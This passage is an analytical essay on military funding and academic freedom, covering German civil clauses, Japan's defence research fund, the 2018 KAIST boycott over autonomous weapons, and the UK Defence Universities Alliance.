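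Kevles is right that there is no neutral version of physics to compare with the real one, but judging independence only requires knowing whether a physicist could have found money to study something of no interest to the armed forces. The 96% figure is good evidence that this would have been hard in 1949, so it supports a claim about scientists' freedom better than it supports Forman's claim about the character of their science.

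MIT's own records suggest that historians could better study a sponsor's effect by comparing what the same laboratories studied under military and civilian funding. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct link to a military purpose. Congress relaxed the law a year later, and MIT found that it did less harm than expected, but the change left the future of MIT's Air Force-funded National Magnet Laboratory in doubt. In July 1971 the National Science Foundation took over the laboratory's basic funding, at what the university called a subsistence level. The Foundation was also taking over MIT's materials science centre from ARPA. If the laboratories' topics hardly changed, that would support Kevles, though it might also mean that scientists had grown used to working on the military's questions.

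A ban on secret research, like those of 1969, would have let a physicist in 1949 publish her results and discuss them with foreign colleagues, but it would not have funded the project she preferred. Stanford University's *Principles Concerning Research* says that scholars should be free to choose their subject and "to seek support from any source". That freedom is less useful when there are few sources. An AI safety researcher at MIT who wants to study whether the Air Force should use an AI system at all could publish her findings, but she would probably need funding from outside the Air Force.

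## Germany and Japan: universities that refuse military research

MIT and Stanford restrict secrecy in research, so their professors may work for the Air Force as long as they can publish. Many universities in Germany and Japan have refused research with a military purpose even when the results can be published. That refusal is now weakening in both countries. Bavaria has forbidden its universities to adopt rules against military research, and in 2026 Japanese universities sent the country's defence ministry a record 291 applications for research money.

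### German civil clauses

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) is a German university's commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen introduced the first in 1986. Goessner (2024), a critic of Bavaria's law, says about 70 universities and colleges have one. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK) has 272 member institutions, so this is perhaps a quarter of the country's total. The states of Bremen and Thuringia have also written a clause into their higher education laws. The trade union ver.di, which wants to keep the clauses, notes that some are much broader than others.

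Even supporters admit that enforcement is the weak point of civil clauses. IMI (2021), a group that campaigns against militarisation, argued that a clause can work only alongside a transparency rule and continuing debate on campus. Without such a rule, a professor who describes her project in civilian terms may never have to defend it. Nobody appears to have counted the projects that civil clauses have stopped. The clauses were also easier to keep for much of their history because less military money was on offer. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2024), a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, military research has lost relative importance in Germany since 1990.

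Civil clauses are harder to apply to research with both civil and military uses. AStA Paderborn's *[Info] Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), a student union's guide for students, gives the example of a robotic arm, which can save lives in everyday use but can also serve an army. If a university refused everything that soldiers might use, it would have to close most of its robotics department. Critics of the clauses fear this reading, which would put whole fields under suspicion. If the university refused only research with a military purpose, the clause would forbid little, because it would allow the arm whenever the applicant named a civilian use.

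### Bavaria forbids the clauses

In July 2024 Bavaria's parliament passed a law to support the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Its bill, which ZaPF, a conference of physics students, quotes in a set of slides, had the stated aim of giving the Bundeswehr "unhindered access" to university research and development. The law made three main changes for universities:

- They should cooperate with the Bundeswehr.
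- They must do so whenever the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, finds that national security requires it.
- They may not restrict research to civilian uses.

According to Goessner, no Bavarian university had a civil clause when such clauses were banned.

A teachers' union, the GEW, and about 200 other plaintiffs challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court. The judges upheld the general duty to cooperate but struck down the compulsory version, according to the court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). In GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), the plaintiffs called this a partial success and emphasised the court's finding that compulsion violated the freedom of science. However, the court based that finding on the narrow ground that Bavaria had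 no power to pass the provision, because only the federal parliament can legislate on national defence. The judges did not decide whether a federal law could impose the same duty.

The court did not decide whether the ban on civil clauses was constitutional either, because it dismissed that part of the case as inadmissible. Only a body with the right of academic self-government could complain that the state had violated that right, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. AStA Paderborn was therefore wrong to tell students that the court had allowed states to ban the clauses. A Bavarian university that wanted a clause could still sue, though it would be suing the state that funds it.

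The judges thought the ban only stops a university from using a civil clause to prevent the owner of an invention from putting it to military use, and does not let the military take anyone's results without permission. They concluded that the ban favours individual researchers' freedom.

### The German debate since 2022

Pressure on the clauses grew after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Soon afterwards the presidents of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, opened a debate about the separation of civilian and military research. *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Scientists for Future, describes growing demands to direct research and teaching towards military and security goals. Several states now want to make military research easier or to ban civil clauses. The trade union ver.di defends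 the clauses, arguing that they follow from the German constitution's commitment to peace, and also calls for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons.

University leaders have taken a position between the two. In April 2026 they adopted a resolution, HRK's *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026), which states that universities contribute to security and determine "the nature and scope of their contribution autonomously". The German text, HRK (2026), defines security-related research as more than purely military work and treats taking part as the researcher's own decision. One university can therefore keep its clause while another builds drones. This is hard to reconcile with Bavaria's law, which bars universities from keeping such a clause.

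### The Science Council of Japan's three statements

Japan's refusal came from the Science Council of Japan, the body that represents the country's scientists. In 1950, a year after it was founded, the Council declared that its members would never take part in scientific research for war. It repeated the pledge in 1967. In both declarations, the Council expressed remorse for scientists' cooperation with Japan's war effort.

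The issue returned in 2015, when the defence ministry began to fund basic research outside the ministry. The Japan Times (2017) traced the scheme to a 2013 security strategy that called for government, business and universities to improve defence technology together. The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which affirmed the two earlier pledges. The Council objected that the ministry chose projects with future defence equipment in mind and that officials, not outside experts, monitored the research. It also feared that the government would interfere with the direction of research and keep some of it secret. It asked each university to set up a review of the aims, methods and possible applications of proposals that might count as military research, but it did not ask for an outright ban.

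The ministry has since answered some of these complaints in writing. In its slides for applicants, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (防衛装備庁, 2026), the ministry's procurement agency promises not to restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify results. Nishiyama (2021) lists the same promises, so they are at least five years old. Outside academics select the projects, and the agency says usefulness for defence equipment is not among their criteria. Agency researchers still monitor progress, but they may not change a project's plan against the researcher's will.

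These terms are more open than those of many civilian contracts and, unlike those of AI Forge's subcontract, they are public. The largest projects receive up to ¥2 billion (about $13 million at 150 yen to the dollar) over five years, whereas AI Forge's first cycle offered at most $1.5 million for one year. The lead researcher must be a Japanese national, and every researcher must belong to an institution in Japan. When a project ends, the agency normally takes back equipment bought under the research contract, although it may agree to lend it. A laboratory that depends on the equipment therefore has a reason to apply again.

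### Did the statements deter applicants?

The yearly budgets, including the draft figure for 2026, and the application figures up to 2025 come from the agency's slides. The 2026 results come from an editorial in a regional newspaper, 信濃毎日新聞's *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026). "Universities" here includes technical colleges and shared university research institutes. The other applicants are companies and public research bodies.

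| Year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Other applications | University projects chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 5 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 |
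| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 |

Despite the pledges of 1950 and 1967, universities sent more than half of the applications in the first year. University applications fell most steeply in 2016, before the new statement, but scruples can't have been much of the reason, because applications from everybody else fell just as sharply. The change in 2017 is more telling, because the budget rose eighteenfold and applications from others roughly quadrupled, while university applications stayed flat and then fell to nine. From 2018 to 2022, universities sent about 11 applications a year and other bodies about 87. A larger budget that suited companies better may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

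A survey by the Council suggests that its statement mattered. In early 2018 it questioned 183 universities and research institutes, of which 135 replied, and published the results in *「軍事的安全保障研究に関する声明」への研究機関・学協会の対応と論点* (2020). Only 22% had ever allowed an application to the fund. About 13% had set up a review of military research because of the statement, and another 33% were considering one, though most of these had no date for a decision. Of the 46 institutions with a policy on applying to the fund, half had introduced it in response to the statement. The Council was measuring its own influence, and universities that cared about the issue may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey shows how a statement with no legal force could stop a professor from applying, because the fund requires her institution's consent and a cautious administration can withhold it. Kansai University,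 for example, barred all its staff from applying, as Japan Today's *Research can be used against peace without the scientists’ knowledge* reports.

The effect lasted about six years. University applications doubled in 2023, nearly doubled again in 2024 and then almost tripled. By 2026 universities accounted for 52% of all applications, almost the same share as in 2015. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, welcomed the figures and said academics' attitude to defence had clearly changed, according to J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026).

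Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the rise to financial pressure as well as geopolitical instability. National universities have received less state funding since they became corporations in 2004, and the regional newspaper's editorial compares their treatment to starving out a besieged town. Shinshu University, in the newspaper's home region, had barred applications because the military might use the results. It reversed that policy in November 2025 and won three projects in the next round, including one on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The university says it reviewed the applications strictly, but the editorial criticises the procedure as unclear.

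The Council's position had also become less clear. In July 2022 it concluded that advanced technology could not simply be divided into military and civilian kinds, and that it was unrealistic to judge all of it by its potential for military use. It said it still opposed military research, as reported in Jiji Press' *軍民技術「区別は困難」 転用めぐり、姿勢変化か* (2022). But a university administrator who wanted to approve a defence partnership could have cited the Council's conclusion as a reason.

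In 2025 Japan decided to turn the Council from a state body into a corporation. The editorial argues that this gives the government more room to interfere and weakened resistance to the fund. The change may have encouraged some of the 291 applicants in 2026, but it cannot have started the trend, because university applications had already quadrupled between 2022 and 2024.

### Whose freedom does a ban protect?

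The case for a ban starts with the disadvantage a professor faces if she refuses defence money and her colleagues accept it. If her department is short of money, the laboratory that takes the defence contract will hire the students and buy the equipment, and she may eventually have to follow. A common rule removes that pressure from everyone at once. Psychologists at Michigan faced it in the 1950s, when they recast their work as surveillance research to get grants. That pressure also explains why Japan's Council saw its statement as a defence of academic freedom, and asked the government to spend more on civilian research instead.

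But a ban takes a choice away from researchers who want to do military research. One institution responded to the Council's survey that restricting research according to who pays for it violates the principle that research should be free, and wouldn't prevent military use anyway. The second point is strong. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について（研究開発）* describes how officials match civilian ministries' research projects to defence needs. For 2026 they matched 90 projects in energy, sensing and computing alone, with a combined budget of about ¥130 billion, ten times that of the defence ministry's fund. A university that refuses money from the fund may therefore still contribute to weapons through a civilian grant.

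Bavaria's court was right that a ban on civil clauses gives individual academics more choice, at least in principle. Yet legislators also used the same law to try to compel universities to work with the Bundeswehr, which suggests that they cared more about military access than about professors' freedom. The ban also takes the decision about refusing military work away from universities, so academics who want a university without military research, and are willing to give up the money, cannot create one.

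Reviewing each project, as Japan's Council proposed in 2017, is a better compromise than either kind of ban. A university can then turn down a contract that lets the sponsor veto papers and accept one that doesn't. Nagoya University already has the beginnings of such a system. Its *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026) tells anyone who wants to join a project under the fund to contact the university's research safety office about three weeks ahead. However, a review protects independence only if the university publishes its criteria and sometimes rejects projects.

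### AI safety research paid for by a defence ministry

Japan's fund already covers AI safety research. The first of the 23 themes in 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマについて* (2026) includes making an AI system's reasoning visible, ensuring safety and robustness, and countering malicious or deceptive data. The team investigating why a classifier mistakes civilian trucks for military ones could apply under this theme with very few changes to its proposal, though the professor would have to be Japanese.

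The Council's rule would cover the truck study because a military body would fund it. In the 2017 report that accompanied its statement, the Council said research may count as military if a military body funds it, if it aims at military use, or if it could lead to military use. The study would therefore go to a university review. The reviewers might well approve it, since the team could use public photographs and publish its error rates. At a university with a blanket ban, nobody would read the proposal. If a civilian ministry paid for the same study, its funding would not be grounds for objection, even though the army could use the published method just as easily.

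German civil clauses restrict research more by its purpose than by who funds it. A general method for explaining a classifier's mistakes has an obvious civilian use, so researchers in Bremen could probably accept defence funding to develop one if the university read its clause narrowly. Testing a Bundeswehr targeting system would be much harder to defend as civilian research. The clause makes no exception for research that might show a weapon is unfit for use, so it could exclude academics from the evaluations that would do most to protect civilians.

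The professor could instead study the targeting system with civilian funding, and argue that looking for its flaws serves peace. A foreign regulator would have less reason to suspect her of trying to please the system's owner. But the Bundeswehr would still have to give her access to the system.

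## KAIST and Hanwha: AI researchers boycott a university

German civil clauses and Japan's statements are limits that universities and scientists set for themselves. In 2018, AI researchers in 30 countries tried to set a limit for a university where none of them worked. They refused all contact with KAIST, a state-run science university in South Korea, until its president promised that a new laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons. He did so, and they called off the boycott five days after announcing it. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), a report for the Dutch peace group PAX, presents the case as evidence that academics can help to prevent such weapons. But KAIST kept its partnership with the arms company Hanwha, and the university's military work has since grown.

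### The centre and the complaint

On 20 February 2018 KAIST and Hanwha Systems, a defence electronics company, opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence at KAIST. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that Hanwha would send staff as projects required. They would work on a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object-tracking software, and Hanwha hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

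Jun also wrote that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", and explained that AI arms would find and eliminate targets without human control. Jun gave missiles and armed quadcopters as general examples of such arms, not as projects at KAIST. The boycotters later blurred this distinction, but they had other grounds for concern. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that the partners' own press release had announced that they were entering the competition for autonomous arms, and that Hanwha's chief executive had talked of combining AI with existing weapons systems.

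KAIST later removed its notice of the opening from its website, but part of the text survives in a letter that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition seeking a treaty against autonomous weapons, sent to South Korea's foreign minister on 5 March. KAIST had described the centre's goal as contributing to "research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence", a milder description than the newspaper's.

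The campaign copied its letter to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, also wrote to him. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Hsu that as far as he knew, Shin had not answered either of them (*Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*). After two weeks, Walsh proposed a boycott.

### The boycott, 4 to 9 April

In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) pledged to boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. The 56 signatories included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Lucy Suchman, who later helped to write the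 study of the Pentagon's solicitations. They also objected to Hanwha because the wider group made cluster munitions. A UN convention prohibits these weapons, but South Korea has not signed it. Hanwha Systems replied that its parent company made the munitions.

The signatories did not ask KAIST to close the centre, cancel the contract or give up other defence research.

The signatories published the letter on 4 April. By then Shin had sent a denial to a trade newspaper, and Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018) carried it the same day. Walsh said that Shin had left "some questions unanswered", and that he had been advised the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. Shin issued an official statement on 5 April, and on 9 April the signatories announced that they would visit and host KAIST researchers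 again. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their press release, which praises Shin's "swift and clear commitment". The signatories did not say whether he had answered Walsh's remaining questions.

### What Shin promised

Shin said that KAIST had no "intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". That alone would have been a weak assurance, because intentions can change. But he also promised that KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". This promise covered the whole university, although the signatories had asked only about the centre.

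The phrase "meaningful human control" is a problem because neither side defined it. Suppose KAIST's software follows a vehicle through drone footage and a soldier decides whether to fire. Most people would probably say the soldier is in control, but many would disagree if he had two seconds to decide and approved every target the software proposed. The researcher who writes the tracking software may never learn which way the army uses it.

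The promise also did not bind Hanwha, which could put KAIST's software into its own weapons. Shin told Times Higher Education that KAIST would be responsible for "educating the researchers and providing consultation". If he was right, Hanwha's staff would do much of the development, and a promise about KAIST's research would not cover their work.

The centre's tasks do not seem to have changed. Shin mentioned logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training to Times Higher Education, and left out object tracking, the task most closely related to targeting. But two days later Taipei Times (2018) reported the university's own list: command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and tracking and recognising objects. Jun had reported the same four tasks in February. On 5 April KAIST also said it would continue to work with Hanwha and would not stop its defence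 research.

The boycott changed what KAIST said about weapons, but there is no public evidence that it changed what the centre did. The promise was not necessarily empty. KAIST may never have planned an autonomous weapon, or it may have quietly dropped an idea for one. Outsiders could not tell, because Shin did not offer a detailed list of projects, a commitment to publish or an inspection.

Russell understood this at the time. "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for," he told Hsu, adding that many signatories thought they would have to monitor KAIST's work. If they did, they do not appear to have published their findings, and no outside body seems to have checked. Hsu's headline, that the boycott threat "terminated" the project, is wrong on the available evidence.

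### What KAIST did afterwards

KAIST did take ethics more seriously, at least in public. Jun (2018) reported in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* that the university's AI institute had set up a group to study how people could stay in control of intelligent systems. The institute held a public forum on AI ethics on 21 June, ten weeks after Walsh called off the boycott, and UnBias' *kaist workshop on taiming ai engineering ethics and policy* (2018) lists him among the invited speakers.

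KAIST also adopted a code of ethics for AI. Its second rule is that AI "in any events should not injure people". Read literally, this would bar KAIST from building AI for almost any weapon, including one that a soldier fully controls, so it is far stricter than Shin's promise. Beck and colleagues, who reprint the code, argue that an ethics committee should assess each new project and that contracts with arms companies should forbid the use of the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. These measures would make such a rule enforceable, but Beck and colleagues do not report that KAIST had taken either.

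Neither KAIST nor Hanwha appears to have published the centre's results or said whether it met its deadline or still exists. But their relationship continued. In August 2020, Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI to choose research projects and test Hanwha's AI platform, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* names KAIST among more than ten partners in a 2025 agreement on defence AI.

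A sister company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened a research centre called the Autonomy Hub at KAIST in July 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, the centre's researchers were to develop self-driving technology for military vehicles until the first half of 2026. The vehicles would navigate rough ground without prior information and keep track of their position when an enemy jammed radio signals.

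KAIST's ties with the armed forces also grew. In 2023 the South Korean army moved its centre for future technology onto KAIST's campus and expanded it to five divisions, including one for AI and cyber research (KED Global, *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*). KAIST's *Research Center* lists another centre, for guidance and control research, founded in 2020 with defence ministry money. Some of these ties were growing before the boycott. KAIST had agreed in 2011 to educate army officers, and signed a further agreement with the army on combat systems in March 2018, while Walsh was waiting for a reply.

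None of this work, as its sponsors describe it, breaks Shin's promise. The Autonomy Hub comes closest to breaking it. A vehicle that can cross a field under jamming might carry supplies or wounded soldiers. But jamming can cut the link to a human operator, so the same ability would be useful in a weapon meant to fight without one. By 2023 KAIST had a new president, Lee Kwang-hyung, who does not appear to have said whether he considers himself bound by Shin's promise.

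### Why KAIST gave way so quickly

KAIST had much more to lose than the people boycotting it. Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea", and it had about 60 professors working on AI. A university with that kind of reputation depends on foreign co-authors, visitors and places to send its students. Because the boycott covered every part of KAIST, a professor with no connection to Hanwha could have lost a collaborator in Toronto or Cambridge, and so had a reason to complain to the president. Each signatory gave up contact with one university, and probably few had a project there they could not do without.

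*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the successes of AI researchers' campaigns to their shared culture and bargaining power. Demand for their skills exceeds supply, so employers and universities find them hard to replace. Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side while avoiding or absorbing one's own. By that definition, the boycott's signatories were in a very strong position.

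KAIST also lost little by giving way, because it could make the promise and keep the contract. South Korea's government had told a UN meeting in 2015 that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". The president of a state university was unlikely to get into trouble for repeating his government's position, especially with new UN talks on these weapons due to begin on 9 April.

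The narrow demand also helped because it concerned the kind of military AI that researchers most dislike. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% opposed work on military logistics as strongly. Walsh accepted some military uses of AI. If he had asked colleagues to boycott KAIST over submarine navigation or pilot training, fewer prominent researchers would probably have signed.

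### Is peer pressure fair?

A boycott can work without a law, a court or access to the contract, which helps when the contract is secret. Bengio thought boycotts were worth trying even if they sometimes failed, because people and governments learn from them about the moral side of AI.

But a boycott interferes with one of the freedoms it might be meant to protect. A KAIST doctoral student who had never heard of the Hanwha centre would have lost the chance to work with 56 leading researchers because of a decision by her university's president. Russell said that he normally had "misgivings" about boycotts but accepted this one because AI researchers broadly agreed about autonomous weapons. That is a reasonable defence of the cause, but it does not address the student's loss.

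Researchers also apply such sanctions unevenly. In February 2019, ten months after the boycott ended, the Canberra campus of Walsh's own university and the University of Queensland announced a study of how to make autonomous weapons behave ethically, funded with AUD 9 million from Australia's defence department. According to Beck and colleagues, the lead researcher wanted to convince people that such weapons could be "a force for good". In the same month the US Army launched an AI task force at Carnegie Mellon, and one of its projects reportedly sought to identify targets in drone footage. Beck and colleagues describe criticism of both ventures but no boycott of the universities involved. There may have been good reasons to treat KAIST differently, but it could fairly have asked for an explanation.

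### Could a boycott work in 2026?

AI Forge's forum has 129 member institutions, including Russell's university. An American researcher who boycotted all of them might have to stop working with her own department, and a European would lose many of the most useful collaborators in the field. Such a boycott would mainly hurt the boycotters, whereas the 2018 boycott mainly hurt KAIST. No single university president could end the dispute with a letter, since none of them can speak for the other 128 members.

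Defence centres have also become ordinary in South Korea. 김 (2026), in *[현장] 명지대-SIA, 국방 AI 센터 출범…"빠른 실전 배치 목표*, reports that Myongji University and the defence AI company SIA opened one in August 2026 to test AI for real military missions. George Mason University, an American university, has also established a centre in Korea, and *George Mason establishes C5I Center Korea* (2026) advertises training there for military leaders. In October the defence ministry opened the first of five planned regional AI centres with Ajou University. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, reports that robots will train there for tasks such as clearing mines, which Walsh had called "a perfect job for a robot" when he ended the boycott.

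The agreement behind the 2018 letter would be harder to reach in opposing AI Forge, which funds research on explaining and controlling AI. Many people who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon would gladly do that research. Belfield warned in 2020 that researchers who favoured an accommodation with the armed forces might be more united than their opponents. The survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which changed the debate about military research in Germany and may have changed researchers' minds elsewhere.

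A smaller sanction might still work. Researchers could decline to rely on a team's safety result, or to co-author its next paper, until the team publishes the publication terms in its contract and all the tests it ran. This would target one project instead of everyone at a university, and a sceptic could check whether the team had complied. It would be weaker against classified work, where the team may be unable to publish the terms or the tests.

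Walsh and his colleagues could have asked for something similar in 2018. They might have suspended the boycott instead of ending it, on condition that KAIST published a yearly list of the centre's projects and explained how a person would control any weapon that used the results. KAIST might have refused, but even then the researchers would have learned more about the centre than they did from the promise.

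## The UK Defence Universities Alliance

Almost 100 British universities competed in 2026 for a partnership with their own defence ministry, eight years after KAIST's president had to defend his university's partnership with an arms company. Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK ‘defence alliance’ to boost research* (2026) reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, launched the Defence Universities Alliance in Manchester on 13 July with 35 founding members. They include Oxford, Edinburgh, Manchester, Bristol, King's College London and University College London (UCL). Cambridge and Imperial College London are not members. Imperial applied but was never told why it was rejected, according to Carrillo (2026) in *Imperial was rejected from the Defence Universities Alliance. We don’t know why*.

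The idea came from the Labour Party. Salmon recalls in *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business* that shortly before the 2024 general election, the Telegraph described a Labour policy paper proposing such an alliance to keep pace with Chinese innovation. The Labour government confirmed the plan in September 2025 and invited applications in April 2026. It planned to admit at most 20 universities at first.

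### Who runs it and what members get

Tim Dafforn, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, and Sherin Aminossehe, its director of growth and missions, chair the alliance for now. They also led the panel that chose the members, according to the ministry's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Senior representatives of the members will sit on a steering committee, and Universities UK, which represents university leaders, will speak there for non-members. The ministry does not appear to have named anyone on the committee. It provides the secretariat and has promised the founding members a part in designing the permanent governance.

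To qualify, a university needed existing links to defence, adequate research security and a signature on the Armed Forces Covenant, a pledge to support service personnel and their families. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026) then gave equal weight to research, to skills and careers, and to "promotion and collaboration". A university with excellent defence research could therefore lose to one that did more to publicise its work.

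Members mostly get contacts and information. The ministry offers them guidance on what defence needs and a chance to influence it, introductions to defence companies, and better access to officials and ministers. Membership brings no money yet, though the ministry has raised the possibility of "dedicated exclusive, or advantaged, funding opportunities". Universities can leave at any time without penalty, but if the ministry introduces exclusive funding, a university that leaves would lose access to it.

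### What members promise

Each member signs *The Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), which commits it to "actively growing" research in fields relevant to defence "to support defence aims and objectives". This is nearly the opposite of a German civil clause. The charter sets no target and names no technology, so a large university could probably comply by hiring a few radar engineers. But a member that decided to keep its defence research at its present size would break this commitment.

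UCL's management has played this down. Musgrove (2026), in *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash*, quotes an email in which the vice-provost's office argued that UCL's application "described our current activities and capabilities" and so committed it to nothing new. That may describe the application fairly, but the charter contains the commitment to grow. The ministry also awarded marks for a clear plan to increase defence research.

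According to the same clause of the charter, the ministry is working with the science department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, to make UKRI's funding support defence aims more. UKRI also funds universities outside the alliance, so a researcher who avoids the defence ministry may still find that her civilian funder has begun to favour the subjects the ministry favours. The charter gives no figures, so nobody can yet tell whether this means a few joint programmes or a large shift.

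Members agree to promote defence jobs "as part of a balanced portfolio of impartial careers guidance" and to support arms companies and the armed forces in attending careers events. They must also publicise their defence research and "the importance of supporting Defence and National Security outcomes". It is hard to see how a university can do this and stay neutral in a campus argument about military research. The publicity could still help outsiders learn which groups do defence work, but it would be incomplete because some of that work is secret. The ministry supplied a standard sentence for applicants to use about projects too sensitive to describe.

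Members also promise to uphold the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, a national code of honesty, rigour and openness in research. The code helps prevent bad research, but universities and sponsors are still free to decide which projects to pursue.

### Protection from foreign interference only

One clause directly protects academic freedom by requiring members to detect and resist "any foreign interference" that threatens their autonomy or the academic freedom of their staff, students and visiting speakers. No clause protects them from interference by the ministry or by British companies. If a Chinese firm pressed a professor to remove an error rate from her paper, the charter would oblige her university to resist. It would not if the request came from a British arms company, although the alliance exists partly to strengthen universities' relationships with such companies. *Universities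 That Targeted Pro-Gaza Students Deepen Links to Arms Trade* (Sandler Clarke, 2026) reports that BAE Systems already has strategic partnerships with four members: Manchester, Strathclyde, Cranfield and Nottingham.

Separately from the charter, the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 applies to universities in England, where 29 of the 35 members are based. It should protect a lecturer who criticises the alliance, but it does not require anyone to fund her research.

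The government had already asked universities for more than the charter does. Two months before the charter appeared, the Office for Students' *Defence-related skills funding competition* (2026) invited English universities to bid for £80 million of the ministry's money to teach computing and engineering. It required bidders to show how they would protect their autonomy and their staff's academic freedom while working with the defence industry. The founding members could get similar protection by asking the ministry to delete the word "foreign" from the charter.

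The ministry can also pressure members through its power to expel them. It will monitor them, and may end a university's membership over national security concerns or "behaviours against the aims of the DUA", a phrase it has not defined. It can suspend a university over its research collaborations. The charter has no rule on nationality like AI Forge's, but a cautious administrator might discourage a professor from working with a Chinese co-author before the ministry objected.

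### Why the universities joined

Pollard presented the alliance as part of preparing for "warfighting readiness". The launch announcement, reproduced in the Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK* (2026), promises skilled graduates and research that brings "battlefield advantage" as well as medical advances for soldiers and veterans. The ministry was blunter in its answers to applicants, writing that the alliance would help to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security", which goes further than helping academics who already want to do defence research.

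University leaders have emphasised continuity. Bristol's vice-chancellor, Evelyn Welch, said that joining reflected the university's existing work and that Bristol would safeguard academic freedom (Brown, 2026, *University of Bristol to join new defence alliance*). Manchester's Duncan Ivison wanted a more strategic approach to work that universities had always done.

UCL's provost, Michael Spence, argued from academic freedom, saying that researchers who want to work on security should have the same "opportunities, networks and funding pathways" as everyone else. This is a good argument against banning defence research, but UCL had no ban to lift, and the ministry says that non-members can still work with it. Spence's argument will become stronger if the ministry reserves money for members, because UCL's researchers would then lose access to that money if their university stayed out.

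### Whether anyone asked the staff

Applications were open from 20 April to 19 May, which left little time for campus debate. None of the 35 universities appears to have put the decision to a staff vote.

At UCL, the students' union president and six other student officers wrote to Spence asking him to withdraw the university's expression of interest and to consult students and staff before going any further. UCL joined anyway, and Spence later said he welcomed debate and would keep membership under review. Glasgow University SRC's *Statement* criticised the university for joining "without consultation" and said student representatives would seek disclosure of its application.

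Staff unions have objected too. UCL's branch of the University and College Union warned of "greater state control". *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that the union's Cardiff and Swansea branches have passed motions against membership. These motions show that the opposition includes academics, but a union branch does not represent all staff, and nobody seems to have surveyed the rest.

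### The campaigners' case and a middle position

The main campaign against the alliance began before universities had finished applying. In *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance* (2026), the campaign group Demilitarise Education called for open votes in university senates. It predicted that the alliance would harm academic freedom by redirecting research from social and environmental problems to military ones and by making universities dependent on military money. Ten organisations endorsed the statement, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Quakers in Britain.

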